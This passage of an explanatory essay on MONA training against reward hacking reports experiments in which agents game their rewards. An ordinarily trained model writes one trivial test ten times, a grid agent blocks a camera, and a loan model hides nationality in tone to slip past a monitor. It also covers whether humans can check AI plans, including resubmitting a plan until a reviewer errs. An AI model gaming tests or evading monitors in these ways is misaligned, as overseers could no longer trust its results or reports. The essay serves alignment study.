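Here $r$ is the reward for a single action, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Because of the sum, an early action gets credit for later rewards, even if it earned them by making an exploit possible. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's forecast, so the agent maximizes

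$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the approval, is how much the overseer expects the action to help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another AI model. Training works as follows.

1. The agent attempts the whole task, as it would in ordinary training.
2. The overseer rates how useful each action seems, without taking into account what happened afterwards.
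3. The developers split the attempt into single steps and give each step only its own immediate reward and approval.
4. They adjust the agent so that it takes highly rated actions more often.

The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve a step that will pay off much later. But it gets no credit for preparing an exploit if the overseer sees no use in the preparation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, the agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, so MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step.

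### Writing tests and pushing boxes

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on short programming problems. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then a program. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. They believe this prompt affected its learning in subtle ways.

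Both training methods used the same ratings. On one problem, writing a program to sort a list, the agent from ordinary training wrote the same test ten times. The test's list, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, was already in order, so a program that returned it unchanged passed every time. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards but worse results on separate, high-quality tests.

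Suppose, for illustration, that thorough tests and repeated tests both earn a reward of 0.09, and the program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests or 0.95 with repeated ones. Ordinary training compares the totals, 0.69 and 1.04, so it favours repeated tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so it gives the agent no reason to abandon the tests it already tends to write. The approval in this experiment didn't reward thoroughness, so an agent that started with poor tests might have kept writing them.

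The block-pushing experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The task ended when the camera detected a box going in, so the designers expected the agent to deliver one. But it could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

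To provide the approval, the researchers calculated how valuable each situation would be to an agent that behaved as intended. An agent that optimized only one step ahead delivered one box, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors some settings gave good results without exploits. If blocking the camera required more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. Designers usually won't know how complicated the easiest exploit is, so they would have to be cautious.

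The team also trained neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the team's published data and adds new runs.

| Training | Exploited the camera | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0% | 11.9% |

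In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always exploited the camera. MONA training still taught it the intended behaviour, so MONA can work even when the agent already knows the exploit.

Real overseers can't calculate the value of ideal behaviour exactly, so Heath, an independent researcher, trained one simple model to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the exploit. He used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best run showed no exploits, but this is weak evidence because the agent usually failed at the task and so had little opportunity to exploit anything. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. The low success rate may therefore come from too little training rather than a lasting drawback of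 learned approval.

### The solutions that approval excludes

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be hard, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because the overseer would have to foresee its value. The same applies to any strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. An overseer who relied on first impressions like Adhikari's would have rejected the gravitational-wave detector with the extra ring.

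MONA doesn't limit an agent to imitating people, though. If the approval correctly forecasts how much of the specified reward an expert would get by taking over after each action, the agent gets at least as much of it as the expert. For example, a game expert might choose a move with a 60 percent chance of winning and overlook one with a 65 percent chance, given the same quality of play afterwards. A MONA agent would learn the second move. If the approval perfectly forecast the results of the best possible play, the agent would learn to play perfectly.

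Developers can therefore recover some of the excluded solutions by improving the overseer's forecasts. Approval during training doesn't have to be immediate, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or even whole research projects.

The most obvious way to improve a forecast is to observe the outcome, but this can bring the exploits back. In another MONA experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively, then relied on that difference in tone when deciding. A monitor that looked for references to nationality found almost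 none. The MONA agent didn't use nationality and scored about as well as possible without that information.

The researchers then based approval on the decisions that a separate, unchanging model made after reading each summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the other model to the rewarded decision. Basing approval on results can allow good strategies that no overseer would have predicted, but it also allows exploits. Novelty and safety therefore conflict, although the experiments don't measure how much of one developers must give up for the other.

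Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think developers can still detect and fix most exploits in time, so it isn't yet worth losing good strategies to prevent them. They expect this to change as agents find strategies that people can't evaluate.

### Whether people can check what they could not invent

Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't usefully review the plans that matter most to him, such as one that would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He expects such a plan to rely on facts that the AI has discovered and people don't know. People therefore couldn't trace all the plan's consequences, just as someone in the thirteenth century couldn't tell from a blueprint why an air conditioner would produce cold air. In his view, people could trace all the consequences before acting only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field.

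In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* from the same year, Christiano calls this view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, verification is much easier than generation in almost every field. He gives no detailed argument, but arithmetic shows that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 may take many attempts, while checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

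Yudkowsky's inference doesn't always hold, because people can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found. But a plan is harder to check than the two numbers. Multiplying them tests everything that matters about them, while a plan can achieve its goal and still have harmful effects that nobody thought to check for.

Christiano also expects AI systems to carry out large projects by combining smaller tasks that give quick feedback, so people wouldn't have to accept or reject one huge plan. He still agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no physical reward signal that an arbitrarily capable AI could safely maximize. He is most optimistic about training in which the reward "gets smarter in parallel with the agent", which would keep the judge's ability close to the agent's.

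John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives an everyday counterexample in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. A badly designed air conditioner was apparently the top-rated new model on Amazon, even though it cools the space directly in front of it while making hot outdoor air leak into the rest of the house. Fake reviews may explain part of its rating, but many buyers presumably felt the cool air and didn't notice the leaks, so using the product wasn't enough to judge it correctly.

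Commenters on *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* checked the example and largely supported it. One concluded that the machine was very weak once the losses were included. Another found that American efficiency standards give 80 percent of the weight to a test where the outdoor air is only 1.6°C warmer than the indoor air. Air that leaks in does little harm in that test, so the official measure was also a poor guide to the machine's performance on a hot day.

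This is good evidence against the claim that checking is easy in almost every field. But the commenter found a likely explanation after only about an hour and a half of reading, which is surely much less time than it takes to design an air conditioner. Checking was fairly easy once someone suspected a problem, but most buyers had no reason to suspect one.

Comparing the difficulty of checking a plan with the difficulty of inventing one also leaves out the effect of repeated attempts. Suppose a reviewer catches a harmful plan 95 percent of the time, and the agent revises the plan after every rejection without making it safer. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, some version has a 51 percent chance of being approved within 14 attempts and a 90 percent chance within 45. An agent that learned from the rejections could succeed sooner. Designers can prevent this by investigating why a plan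 failed review before letting the agent submit another version.

### Explanations, trials and reversible steps

An explanation helps if people can check it without trusting the optimizer. A separate mathematical analysis provided such an explanation for the photon experiment that Krenn had been convinced was wrong. A machine-checked proof can also be verified without trusting the optimizer. An explanation from the optimizer itself is weaker evidence if the optimizer has learned which explanations people find convincing.

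People can also test a solution on a small scale without understanding it. A thirteenth-century family could run an air conditioner in one room and feel the result. They would also have to measure the temperature in the other rooms to catch the flaw in Wentworth's example. A small trial can miss harms that appear slowly, affect something nobody measures, or occur only at full scale.

Yudkowsky's greatest concern is a plan that people can try only once, because failure would leave nobody able to correct it. Christiano agrees that the first attempt at a sufficiently dangerous task has to succeed, but he thinks people can learn a lot beforehand by studying failures in weaker systems and testing proposed solutions on those systems. That seems right for failures that weaker systems already show, but it is less reassuring about failures that only a stronger system could produce.

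If people can undo a step, they don't have to understand it fully in advance. Sumner's team released the new version of Bun with 19 faults that its tests had missed, then corrected them. But nobody can take back a published secret, or easily contain a virus that has spread. People also have to notice that a step went wrong before they can undo it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that people can probably fix the problems they can see, so research should concentrate on situations where trial and correction fails.

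Heath mentions a trading strategy that could defeat all three kinds of check. It makes small, steady profits while building up the risk of a rare, enormous loss. Suppose it earns 0.5 in most months but has a 1 percent chance each month of losing 100. It loses about 0.5 a month on average, yet a six-month trial has a 94 percent chance of showing only profits. The firm can't reverse the loss, and the optimizer's explanation might cover only the profits. The firm could limit the damage by investing less, but its profits in good months would fall by the same proportion.
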